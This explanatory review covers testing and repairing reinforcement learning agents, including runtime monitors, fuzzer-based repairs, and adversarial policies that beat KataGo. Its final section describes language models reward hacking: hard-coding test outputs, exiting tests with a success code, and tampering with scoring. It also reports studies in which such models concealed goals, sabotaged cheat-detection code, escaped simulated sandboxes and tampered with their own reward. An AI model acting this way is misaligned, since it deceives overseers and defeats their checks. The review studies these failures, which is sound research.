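A runtime monitor predicts safety violations but doesn't choose a different action. *SMARLA* (2023) introduces a monitor that estimates the probability of a violation at every step, with a confidence interval. It uses only the agent's Q values, so it needs no access to the network's weights and can work with any kind of input. For now it works only with agents trained by Q-learning. Zolfagharian (2024) argues in *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* that agents need such a monitor because testing can't anticipate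 every situation they will meet in use.

The operator has to decide when the monitor should raise an alarm. Suppose the threshold is a 50% chance of a violation, and the monitor estimates 60%, with a confidence interval from 40% to 80%. An alarm based on the estimate would sound now, but one based on the lower end of the interval would not. Using the lower end should cause fewer false alarms but leave less time to react. When the alarm sounds, something else, such as a human driver or an emergency brake, still has to take over.

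LEGIBLE, the method in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, also works while the agent runs, but it gets its corrections from the agent's own good decisions. It records 600 episodes and extracts simple rules about which actions the agent takes or avoids. It then extends each rule by symmetry, a form of metamorphic relation. In PAC-Man, for example, an agent may have learned not to go north when that direction has a wall and no food. Rotating this rule produces matching rules for east, south and west, which the agent may not have learned.

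LEGIBLE tries each extended set of rules for 100 or 250 episodes and considers it further only if the average reward rises significantly. It then adds the successful sets one at a time and keeps each one that raises the reward again. A rule can require or block an action. If the rules that apply require exactly one action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it takes the unblocked action with the highest Q value.

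The researchers trained five agents in each of six PAC-Man levels and five driving tasks. The table gives their average rewards.

| Environment | Original agent | With rules | Trained for twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-Man, small | 1,024 | 1,269 | 1,018 |
| PAC-Man, small, no capsules | 451 | 636 | 448 |
| PAC-Man, medium | 1,340 | 1,601 | 1,371 |
| PAC-Man, medium, no capsules | 841 | 1,050 | 789 |
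| PAC-Man, original size | 1,591 | 2,014 | 1,552 |
| PAC-Man, original size, no capsules | 785 | 1,195 | 796 |
| Highway | 41.7 | 110.4 | 68.9 |
| Highway, fast version | 48.1 | 193.8 | 74.3 |
| Merging | 23.8 | 28.7 | 25.6 |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 12.7 | 11.7 |
| Roundabout | 361.0 | 777.2 | 499.0 |

The rules raised the average reward in all 11 environments, and each gain was larger than the gain from doubling the training. The gain in the intersection environment was small enough to be due to chance. The largest gain was in the fast version of the highway task. The researchers report it as 273% in one place and 274% in another, but the averages in the table give 303%.

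These gains are in reward, and the researchers did not measure safety separately. A driving agent might get more reward by crashing less or simply by going faster. The scores may also be slightly too high if they come from the same episodes that LEGIBLE used to choose its rules.

Symmetry doesn't explain all of the improvement. In three of the five driving tasks, randomly generated rules helped more often than the symmetrical ones, perhaps because the agents were weak enough for many arbitrary changes to help. Enforcing rules also works poorly for agents trained with on-policy methods such as Proximal Policy Optimization.

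### What people have to provide

All of these methods require someone to define bad behaviour or good performance. They differ in what else people have to provide.

| Method | What people provide |
|---|---|
| Safe examples (Tappler and colleagues) | A simulator that can replay actions, a task that search can solve or human examples, and a measure of how close two states are |
| Learned penalty (Carmel and Katz) | Thousands of labelled actions, and quantities for the tree to use |
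| Safety critic (Boetius and Leue) | A numerical measure of safety, and a tool that finds counterexamples |
| Guard's corrections (Zhou and colleagues) | A model of how the system moves, which can be approximate, and access to the policy's weights |
| Changing single cells (Kresse and colleagues) | A model that covers everything the system can do, and a controller divided into cells |
| Gated correction (Guan and Li) | A definition of safe states, and a simulator for training the correction |
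| Shield | A safety rule and a model for looking ahead |
| Monitor (*SMARLA*) | Safe and unsafe episodes to learn from, an alarm threshold, and something that can take over |
| Extended rules (*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*) | The symmetries of the task, and a reward that reflects what they want |

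## Do repairs hold on cases they were not tuned on?

A repair usually reduces failures on new cases of the kind used to make it. On other kinds it is unreliable, and it can leave the agent worse than before. A tester can check a repair in three ways, each stricter than the last:

- Run the agent on the same failures that were used to repair it. It could pass by learning the right moves for those situations alone.
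- Run it on fresh cases from the same generator, meaning the fuzzer or other method that produced those failures. The cases are new, but they probably resemble the old ones.
- Run it on cases from a different generator, which may expose weaknesses that the repair data never touched.

The tester also has to check that the agent still succeeds where it used to. One of the repaired Mario agents passed nearly all its tests but failed at a point that no test covered. Carmel and Katz reported reductions only for the behaviour they had penalised.

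### Six repairs of one walking robot

Kang and colleagues repaired a BipedalWalker agent separately with the failures found by each of six testing methods, then tested every repaired agent with all six methods. They considered MountainCar too simple, and CARLA would have taken more than a month of training. The agent's network has 690,000 weights. Its training method, Truncated Quantile Critics, estimates a range of possible returns for each action and drops the highest estimates to avoid overestimating returns.

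Each repair went like this:

1. Run one testing method on the original agent for 12 hours and collect the failures.
2. Break the failing runs into transitions, which are single steps of experience. Put 10,000 of these in a replay buffer with 90,000 normal transitions from the agent's original training.
3. Train the agent on the buffer for 50,000 updates without letting it act. Each failure transition is ten times as likely to be drawn as a normal one. The learning rate is 10⁻⁷, which keeps each change to the weights very small.
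4. Test the repaired agent for another 12 hours.

Failure transitions make up a tenth of the buffer, but the weighting raises their share of the training examples to

10 × 10,000 / (10 × 10,000 + 90,000) ≈ 53%

These transitions record what the agent did before it fell and include no examples of what it should have done. The agent can learn to expect less reward from the actions that failed, but it has to use its own value estimates to find better ones.

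The table shows how the number of distinct failures changed after each repair. A plus sign means that the testing method found more failures than before, so the agent got worse.

| Repaired with failures from | Random testing | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | G-Model | SeqDivFuzz | Quality-diversity search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8.1% | −24.5% | −0.2% | −7.9% | +15.3% | −51.2% |
| MDPFuzz | −10.7% | −19.5% | −0.7% | −9.1% | +23.5% | −59.3% |
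| CureFuzz | +47.8% | +26.1% | 0.0% | −13.1% | +17.6% | −57.7% |
| G-Model | +27.6% | +15.3% | −2.4% | −14.1% | +17.6% | +2.9% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −17.5% | −6.7% | −2.0% | −11.9% | −11.8% | −79.5% |
| Quality-diversity search | +15.1% | +30.7% | −1.5% | −19.5% | +22.4% | −41.5% |
| Failures found before repair | 4,399 | 8,952 | 804 | 773 | 85 | 2,418 |

A developer who retested each agent only with the method that supplied its repair data would see no harm, since five of the six counts fell and CureFuzz's stayed the same. This check is a little easier than one on entirely new cases, because the second run starts from the same seeds as the first.

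The results look much worse for the other 30 combinations, and in 12 of them the agent failed more often after repair. After the agent was repaired using failures from quality-diversity search, the same search found 41.5% fewer failures, but MDPFuzz found 30.7% more, up from 8,952 to 11,702.

Five of the 12 increases are in the SeqDivFuzz column, where the count rose from 85 to between 98 and 105, and counts this small can easily vary by ten or more by chance. Another is a rise of only 2.9%. The remaining six are more convincing. The repairs based on CureFuzz, G-Model and quality-diversity search each made the agent worse under both random testing and MDPFuzz, the two methods that found the most failures.

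Kang and colleagues attribute the 41.5% improvement to the variety of failures that quality-diversity search finds. But those failures may simply be easy to remove, since four of the other five repairs in the table reduced them by more.

The CureFuzz column is nearly useless for measuring repair, since every entry is between -2.4% and 2.4%. In the main experiment, CureFuzz found exactly as many failures as it had seeds, and a similar ceiling probably applied here. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025), which introduced CureFuzz, reports that the failures it finds can be used to repair agents. The ceiling might hide some improvement on CureFuzz's own tests, but it can't explain why random testing found 47.8% more failures after the repair.

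Only the SeqDivFuzz repair helped in every column, with reductions of between 2.0% and 79.5%. (The paper's text gives 17.5% as the lower end, but its table has four smaller values.) Kang and colleagues think this repair helped consistently because SeqDivFuzz discards repetitive runs. Variety of behaviour can't fully explain the result, because SeqDivFuzz's failures in the main experiment fell into only two groups of behaviour, compared with about 16 for quality-diversity search, whose repair transferred badly. However, SeqDivFuzz's failures started from more varied terrain.

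The small number of failures may also have helped. If the 10,000 transitions were spread evenly, each of the 85 failures would contribute about 118, enough to include the steps where the robot could still have avoided failure, while each of MDPFuzz's 8,952 failures would contribute about one. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

These results come from one agent in one environment. The counts before repair are also lower than in the main comparison, by about two-thirds for quality-diversity search. The set-up evidently changed, so the percentages are meaningful only if the set-up stayed the same before and after each repair. A seventh agent, trained further on only normal transitions, would have shown how much of the change comes from extra training itself.

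### Recognising a fall is easier than preventing one

Kang and colleagues also used the failures to train networks that predict a fall, and these transferred much better. Each predictor takes as input the observations and actions from 25 consecutive steps, which are the last 25 before the fall in a failing run and a randomly chosen stretch in a successful one. Falls made up 30% of the samples, so a predictor that always predicted "safe" would be right 70% of the time.

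Across all 36 combinations of training and test data, accuracy was between 93% and 100%. The share of safe samples that set off a false alarm was mostly below 1% and never above 5.2%. The lowest accuracy, 93.2%, came from a predictor trained on failures found by random testing and tested on those found by CureFuzz. Its false alarm rate was only 0.24%, so nearly all its errors were missed falls, which works out to about 22% of the falls.

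Recognising danger might transfer to new kinds of fall even when a repair does not. Robots that trip on a step and robots that topple backwards fail in different ways, but both are probably losing their balance 25 steps before the end. A predictor only has to detect this, whereas a repair has to change an earlier decision, and the right change may differ between kinds of fall.

The predictor also does not change the agent, so it is tested on falls by the same policy it learned from. A repair changes the policy, which can take the robot into situations it never reached before, so a predictor trained on the old agent might do worse on the repaired one.

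The high accuracy doesn't show that a warning would come in time, because the predictors were given only the last moments of each failing run. They also weren't tested specifically on stumbles that the robot recovers from, which are probably rare in random stretches of successful runs.

False alarms would also add up in continuous use. A run of 300 steps contains 12 separate stretches of 25 steps. If each stretch has an independent 0.24% chance of a false alarm, about 2.8% of successful runs will have at least one. Only 1.6% of the original agent's runs end in a fall, so most alarms would be false.

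Pang and colleagues instead built a detector that compares the network's neuron activations with those from normal and failing runs. It scored above 0.78 on each of their five systems, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. They tested it only on failures from the fuzzer that had supplied its training data, so these scores are not evidence that it would detect failures from other sources.

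### Other tests on held-out cases

Pang and colleagues reported a far more successful repair than any of those on the walking robot. They repaired the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which were trained by supervised learning, not reinforcement learning. They labelled the crash frames by hand with actions that would avoid the collision, and fine-tuned the networks on 13,600 frames from crashes and 13,600 from randomly chosen runs. After the repair, the same fuzzer found 29 crashes in 12 hours instead of 139, a reduction of 79%.

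When Kang and colleagues repaired their agent using the failures MDPFuzz had found, the number of failures MDPFuzz found fell by only 19.5%. The hand labels are a likely reason for the difference, since they gave the networks the actions to take instead. The aircraft task is also simpler, with only five inputs.

Pang and colleagues checked for side effects by comparing the average reward on 3,000 normal starting states before and after the repair. It went from 30.73 to 30.74. This rules out widespread damage but not a few new failures. If ten runs had each lost 30 points, the average would have dropped by only 0.1, and slight improvements in other runs could have hidden the drop. They did not test the repaired networks with a different fuzzer.

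*Agentic-Teacher*, in which an AI agent writes programs that rescue a robot from its failures, tested the repaired robot from new starting conditions. With 50 runs per task, the robot's success rate rose from 79.4% to 87.8% on one set of ten tasks and from 80.4% to 90.6% on another. Training on the robot's own successful runs, without repairs, raised the rates to 81.4% and 85.2%, so about a quarter of the first gain and half of the second might have been possible without the repairs. Some faults also remained. In a task with two moka pots, the robot stopped misaligning its gripper with the handle, which had happened in 22% of runs, but obstructions on the way to the second pot fell only from 10% to 8%.

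Unfamiliar surroundings are a harder test for repairs. The drone policy in *AeroRSI* learned by imitating expert demonstrations and was repaired by further imitation learning, so it is not a reinforcement learning agent. After three rounds of repair, its success rate rose from 48.4% to 75.3% on new routes through places where it had trained. In places it had never visited, the rate rose from 36.9% to 46.2%, a gain about a third as large.

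Repairs by language-model agents may have similar limits. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) reports that programs these agents had repaired to handle one change did no better under other changes. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) also found limited gains on held-out tasks.

Driving research has the most tests of agents on scenarios from generators not used in their training, although it mostly trains agents on dangerous scenarios throughout instead of repairing finished agents. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) compared agents trained on ordinary recorded traffic with agents whose training included deliberately dangerous traffic, averaging results over six reinforcement learning algorithms. In all five test environments, agents trained with any of the methods for generating dangerous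 traffic crashed less often than agents trained on recorded traffic alone. With the paper's own method, the crash rate fell from 20.9% to 15.9% in recorded traffic and from 33.9% to 26.3% in scenarios from SAGE, a generator those agents had not trained on.

These agents could try alternatives and see the results, which the walking robot could not do during its repair. That may be why their training transferred better, though the tasks differ in too many ways to be sure.

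Other driving results are more mixed. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), which introduced SAGE, found that agents tended to avoid collisions best in scenarios from the generator they were trained with. Performance dropped more on another generator's scenarios when the training generator was less adaptable. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) held out two of every ten routes and reported a 3.1% reduction in the collision rate on them.

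In all seven test settings in *RCG* (2025), agents trained on dangerous scenarios from a generator called GOOSE succeeded less often than agents trained without dangerous scenarios. Even on GOOSE's own scenarios, their success rate was 36.3%, compared with 41.0% for the other agents. Success rates varied by several points between training runs, so some of the seven differences may be chance.

Training with a generator called CAT reduced crashes from 39.0% to 28.5% of runs, averaged over the seven settings, but the share of runs in which the car left the road rose from 24.9% to 34.7%. The success rate hardly changed, although counting only crashes would have suggested a clear improvement.

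### Why repairs break what used to work

Kang and colleagues ran each repaired walking robot on 1,000 random configurations that they had set aside. The original agent had failed on 16 of them. They report each repaired agent's failure rate and its rate of regression faults. Subtracting the regression faults from the total failures gives the number of old failures that remained.

| Repaired with failures from | Old failures remaining | New failures | Total |
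|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| MDPFuzz | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| CureFuzz | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| G-Model | 2 | 11 | 13 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| Quality-diversity search | 4 | 15 | 19 |

Every repair removed between 10 and 14 of the 16 old failures but also created between 9 and 20 new ones, which a test on the old cases alone would miss. With failures from quality-diversity search, the total failure rate rose from 1.6% to 1.9%. The SeqDivFuzz repair was the only one that helped against all six testing methods, but it broke as many cases as it fixed, 14 of each.

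None of the totals differs from 16 by enough to rule out chance. The repair based on random testing has the worst total, yet 12 hours of random testing found 8.1% fewer failures after that repair. The longer test is the better guide to the overall failure rate because it includes thousands of failures. Some of the new failures may also be due to chance. When *AeroRSI* flew the same drone policy twice, the outcome changed on about a quarter of the routes. Running the unrepaired robot twice would have shown how many failures appear or disappear without any repair.

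Still, regressions are to be expected when a network uses the same weights in every situation. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, describe how this happens in reinforcement learning. An agent may already be able to play the second half of a game but need to improve at the first. Further training begins with experience from the first half only, and the weights change to suit it. By the time the agent reaches the second half, it may have forgotten how to play it. Wołczyk and colleagues found that this forgetting is common and often catastrophic. Standard methods for retaining knowledge reduced it, and in the game NetHack they helped raise the best score for a neural network from about 5,000 to over 10,000.

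One such method is the mixture described earlier for *AeroRSI*, which adds examples of the policy's current behaviour to the repairs. The examples cover 1,990 states from successful flights. With λ as the share given to these states, the policy minimises

(1 − λ) × error on the repairs + λ × error on the retained actions

The researchers set λ to 0.2. The drone collided on 29.5% of routes when the first round included the retained states, and on 32.0% when it did not. Without them, the drone also turned more often, in 19.6% of its actions rather than 15.8%, because 30% of the repairs were turns and it had started turning in other states too. The success rate was almost the same either way, and both versions collided less than the original policy, which collided on 38.6% of routes. Retention therefore helped modestly in this case, and most of the benefit came from the repairs.

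The 90,000 normal transitions in the walking robot's buffer were meant to serve a similar purpose, but they guide the agent less strongly because they record past experience and don't require it to keep its current actions. If training on the failures changes the agent's value estimates, its actions in normal states can change too.

*RADIUM* (2024) limits how much the repair changes the policy's weights. It adds a penalty proportional to ‖θ − θ₀‖² to the average shortfall on the predicted failures, where θ₀ is the original weights and θ is the repaired ones. This needs no examples of good behaviour, but a small change in the weights can still change a close decision, including one that matters. The minimally deviating repair described earlier measures closeness by the policy's actions, which is nearer to what a developer wants to preserve.

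A repair can expose a failure that the old one was hiding, so a new failure is not always a regression. For example, a drone that hits the first tree on its route never reaches the second. On training routes where the *AeroRSI* policy failed both before and after its first repair, the two failures were typically 40 metres apart, compared with 13 metres when the same policy flew twice. Later versions of the policy could still complete between 87% and 89% of the repairs. Training a second time on the first round's repairs brought the success rate to 60.3%, while collecting and fixing new failures from the repaired drone brought it to 66.0%.

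## Do repairs hold against an opponent that adapts?

In the games where researchers have tested repaired agents against adapting opponents, the agents mostly beat the attacks used to repair them but then lost to new attacks aimed at the repaired version. The fuzzers that retested the walking robot could choose only how each run began. In a two-player game, a tester can also train the other player, which acts at every step, to make the agent fail.

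An adversarial policy is an agent trained only to make one fixed agent, the victim, lose. Because the victim doesn't change, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment. If T gives the next state after both players act, the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process with the transition function

T′(s, a) = T(s, a, b), where b is the victim's action in state s

The attacker can then train the adversary with any reinforcement learning method, rewarding it for winning. This requires many games against the victim but not access to the victim's weights. To check a repair, the tester repeats the training against the repaired victim.

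### Losing to an opponent on the ground

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated humanoid robots that had learned to run past a blocker, take or save penalties, or wrestle. These victims had trained against earlier versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps, while each adversary trained for 20 million.

In the running game, the adversary lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversary won 86% of games, while a normal blocker won 47%. When the runner couldn't see the adversary's position, it won 99% of games, so the sight of the adversary was causing the falls. Opponents that moved randomly or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so strange behaviour alone wasn't enough to beat the runner.

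In the wrestling game, a wrestler loses at once if it falls, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. In 88% of games, one victim fell over while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than normal opponents did.

The researchers then trained the runner further against its adversary, whose win rate dropped to about 10%. A runner that trained only against the adversary could no longer play well against a normal blocker. Including games against the normal blocker in the training helped, but that blocker still won 57% of the time, about ten percentage points more than before the repair.

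New adversaries trained against the repaired runners won at least as often as the old one had, but they now won by lying where the runners would trip over them. Gleave and colleagues took this as a sign that the repair had protected the runners against being confused, and suggested that repeated rounds of attack and repair might protect them against more tactics.

### How a poor player beats KataGo

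The robots were not especially good at their games, so their weaknesses might have come from limited skill. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. It chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the amount of search is measured in "visits" per move.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries against a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, but could not read its weights. The first weakness it found was in how KataGo ended games. A game ends when both players pass. The adversary left a few stones in KataGo's territory, which stopped that territory from scoring under the computer rules in use, but KataGo passed anyway and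 lost. The attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and took about 20 GPU-days to train (a GPU-day is one day of running one graphics processor, here a V100).

The researchers patched this by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. But repeating the attack on the patched program exposed a more serious weakness.

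In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by filling every empty point next to it. As *Adversarial policies in Go* describes the attack, it has three stages:

1. The adversary builds a small group, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones.
2. The adversary surrounds the ring from outside.
3. KataGo fails to notice that the ring is in danger, and the adversary captures it.

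KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, which an amateur would find easy. But it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

This cyclic attack won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays well beyond the level of the best humans. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues estimated this at 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and a later estimate was 10%. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs.

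People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would virtually never lose.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions where such a ring was forming. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo using 32 visits. After another 1,155 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 47% of games against KataGo using 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

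### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this repair and two other defences. In the table, "old attack" means an attack the defence was trained against, except for the new architecture, where it means the original cyclic attack. The attacker's compute is given as a percentage of the victim's total training compute and includes the training of any earlier adversary the attacker was built from.

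| Defence | Old attack wins | New attack wins | Victim's visits in the new attack | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 0% | 65% | 4,096 | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 0% | 91% ("gift" attack) | 512 | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | 3% | 75% | 4,096 | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | A few per cent | 59% (ninth adversary) | 4,096 | 26% |
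| Nine rounds of attack and repair | A few per cent | 81% (fresh adversary) | 512 | 5% |
| New architecture | 2.5% | 78% | 65,536 | 467% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could then capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from both new attacks to its training. By May the gift attack won none of 200 games, and the December ring attack won 3%. But a new ring attack won 75% of games, and 56% when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

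Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of repair and attack. In each round, they trained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, then trained the adversary against the repaired version. Each repaired version soon beat the adversary it had trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and usually beat all the earlier adversaries too. The ninth adversary still won 42% of games against the final version, even at 65,536 visits.

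All the adversaries captured rings, though the size and position of the ring and of the group inside it varied. These differences hardly matter to a human defender, but the repaired network's defence didn't transfer from one variation to the next. The fresh adversary in the table started from an early version that did not yet use rings, and it too learned to capture them.

The repair gave only partial protection, and it also weakened ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the unrepaired KataGo won 66% of games against the final repaired version.

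The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, a possible cause of the weakness. Such a network combines information from small neighbourhoods, so it might have trouble with a ring that spans much of the board. A comment on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* predicted that, if so, retraining would only move the weakness around. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached top human level at 32,768 visits. Without any training on the new program, the original cyclic attack won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the attack won 78% at 65,536 visits.

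This is good evidence that convolution isn't the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, since a program that plays only copies of itself may rarely explore such positions. The result doesn't show that the new program took little compute to beat. The program trained for only 563 GPU-days, and adapting the old adversary took about 409, or 73% as much, on top of the 2,223 already used for that adversary.

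### KataGo and competitive games since 2024

A network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers may do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that alternating the two cut an adversary program's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. This is a large improvement, but it was measured against one adversary. Given the results above, it is weak evidence of how the network would fare against a new adversary trained to beat it.

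KataGo has since moved to transformer models, and a September 2026 update on its training site describes their training as fast and healthy. There seems to be no published attack on these networks yet. The vision transformer result is a reason to test them before assuming that the weakness is gone.

PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reported that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a best-of-three match against KataGo in July 2026. He received a two-stone head start, and KataGo had 20 seconds per move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He won the second game with ordinary strong play, using a long standard opening to reduce the space in which KataGo could catch up and then protecting his lead. The contrast with the cyclic attack is striking, even allowing for different versions and time limits. Shin needed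 two extra stones, while a much weaker player who knew KataGo's weakness could give it nine and still win.

Training against a varied population of opponents is a common proposal for avoiding the blind spots of self-play. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) tested several methods in the fighting game Street Fighter by training new opponents against fixed agents. When the two sides had learned independently with Proximal Policy Optimization, the new opponents won 96% of matches against one side and 91% against the other. Population methods helped, but the work concludes that current algorithms struggle to produce agents that opponents can't exploit.

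### What would count as success

Repairs are unlikely to make a Go program unbeatable, because perfect play is unattainable. Tseng and colleagues propose three more realistic standards.

- *Human robustness.* There should be no point in a game where a person of ordinary skill could take over and reliably do substantially better, without hindsight. Every defended program failed this, since an amateur could have saved the ring.
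- *Training cost.* It should take a lot of compute to train an opponent that beats the agent at a given rate without using more search than the agent.
- *Benefit from search.* The agent should quickly overcome an attack when it gets more time to think. The defended programs improved with search, but against the strongest adversaries they needed more of it than they would to beat a copy of themselves.

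The compute needed to train a successful attack is probably the most useful of these measures to a developer, because it can show progress before an agent is fully secure. But experiments can only put an upper limit on it. An attack that succeeds after 1,000 GPU-days shows that at most 1,000 are needed, but even if that attack had failed, a better method might succeed with fewer. The rule of three has no equivalent here, because the attacks tried are not random draws from all possible attacks.

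In the KataGo results, attacking the repaired program took somewhat more compute, mainly when the program searched deeply. The original adversary needed 2,223 GPU-days of training to win 97% of games at 4,096 visits. The ninth adversary used 7,337, counting all the training it was built on, and won 59%. The fresh adversary plateaued at 4% at that search depth. At 256 visits, however, the fresh adversary passed 60% after 500 GPU-days, fewer than the original adversary had needed to learn to beat the unrepaired program.

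Adapting an existing attack to KataGo's versions of May 2023, December 2023 and May 2024 took 1,155, 1,098 and 293 additional GPU-days. The drop to 293 doesn't show that KataGo had become easier to beat, because Tseng and colleagues think a long training schedule slowed the December attack. But an attacker can clearly reuse earlier work, so a developer should count the additional compute needed for the next attack as well as the total.

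The attacker's share of compute also depends on what it is compared with. The fresh adversary used 5% as much compute as the victim's entire training, most of which had gone into learning ordinary Go. It used about 21% as much as the nine rounds, which added about 6,600 GPU-days to KataGo's training.

Finding new attacks for the repair also took 18 times as much compute as training the defence. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program, and that finding attacks with less compute would help. They also suggest updating the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it, so that the attacker can't practise indefinitely against a fixed version.

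### Agents without an opponent

Go should favour the defender because KataGo is far stronger than any human, its opponent can only make legal moves, and resisting attacks is part of playing well. Tseng and colleagues therefore expect robustness to be harder to achieve in less restricted settings.

However, an agent with no opponent doesn't have to meet the same standard. A walking robot should be judged by how often it fails on the ground it will actually cross. Adversarial testing measures how badly an agent can do against the worst opponent the attacker can find. The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose a dangerous ring forms in one ordinary game in 100,000, and a program always loses when it does. This flaw would barely affect the program's results in ordinary play, but it could lose nearly every game once opponents learned to build rings.

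An adversarial search is still useful for such an agent, because it can reveal faults that don't appear in ordinary use. Players had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the cyclic weakness before they did. For a robot, the adversary could control pushes or the slope of the ground, within limits that another policy could handle.

Driving lies in between, since other road users mostly aren't trying to cause a crash but do react to the car. An adversary with full control of another vehicle could ram the car, which would reveal nothing about the policy. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) deals with the same problem in cooperative games, where a plain adversary reduced every victim's score to zero by refusing to do its share of the task. Its method limits the adversary to behaviour that would make sense with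 some partner. The limited adversary still cut one agent's score from 240 to 4.6 by exploiting that agent's reliance on the two players always moving around each other clockwise.

An attacker can also be a bystander, neither the agent's opponent nor its partner. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains bystanders to make a victim fail at its own task. In its tests of existing defences, one form of adversarial retraining worked under three conditions, none of which holds for a car in traffic: the game was zero-sum, a single victim faced a single adversary, and the defender already knew the attacker's agent.

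## How do testing and repair fare on language models trained by reinforcement learning?

Language models trained by reinforcement learning exploit flaws in their rewards much as game-playing agents do, and experiments suggest that this behaviour can spread to tasks that didn't reward it. Repairs don't always carry over to new kinds of work. In one study, a model given safety training in conversations still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Language models are also harder to test than walking robots, because whether a model cheated can depend on what its instructions meant.

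### How language models earn rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In Markov decision process terms, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. An episode is a whole answer, or a longer task in which the model runs programs, edits files and reads the results. Developers first train the model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make highly rewarded answers more likely.

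The reward may come from tests, as when a program runs the model's code and checks the output, or from a grader, often another language model that marks answers against written criteria. Developers also use human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and its scores serve as the reward for training the language model.

None of these measures exactly what the developers want. If three tests check a sorting function, a program that stores the three expected outputs will pass without sorting anything. Reward models can also learn to favour irrelevant features. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes how a reward model at OpenAI gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention them, and so did new models whose training data included those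 answers.

An agent that can edit files can also tamper with the test. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task's set-up. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models tasks with tempting shortcuts and found exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. On identical tasks, DeepSeek-R1-Zero cheated substantially more than DeepSeek-V3, a sibling trained less heavily by reinforcement learning.

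### Cheating that spreads

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. One way to manipulate rewards is to end the test program early with the exit code for success, so that no test can fail.

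The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and concealing its goals. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. The researchers had supplied the hints and chosen environments where the tricks worked, so this figure is not an estimate for ordinary models.

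*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) summarises a second Anthropic study, from August 2026, which used training environments with accidental flaws. The researchers trained a large model on 80 environments that a model had exploited in at least one real training run, or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. They then placed it in simulated scenarios, where another language model made up the results of its actions. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), attacked simulated companies' systems and tampered with its own reward function. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on building bioweapons.

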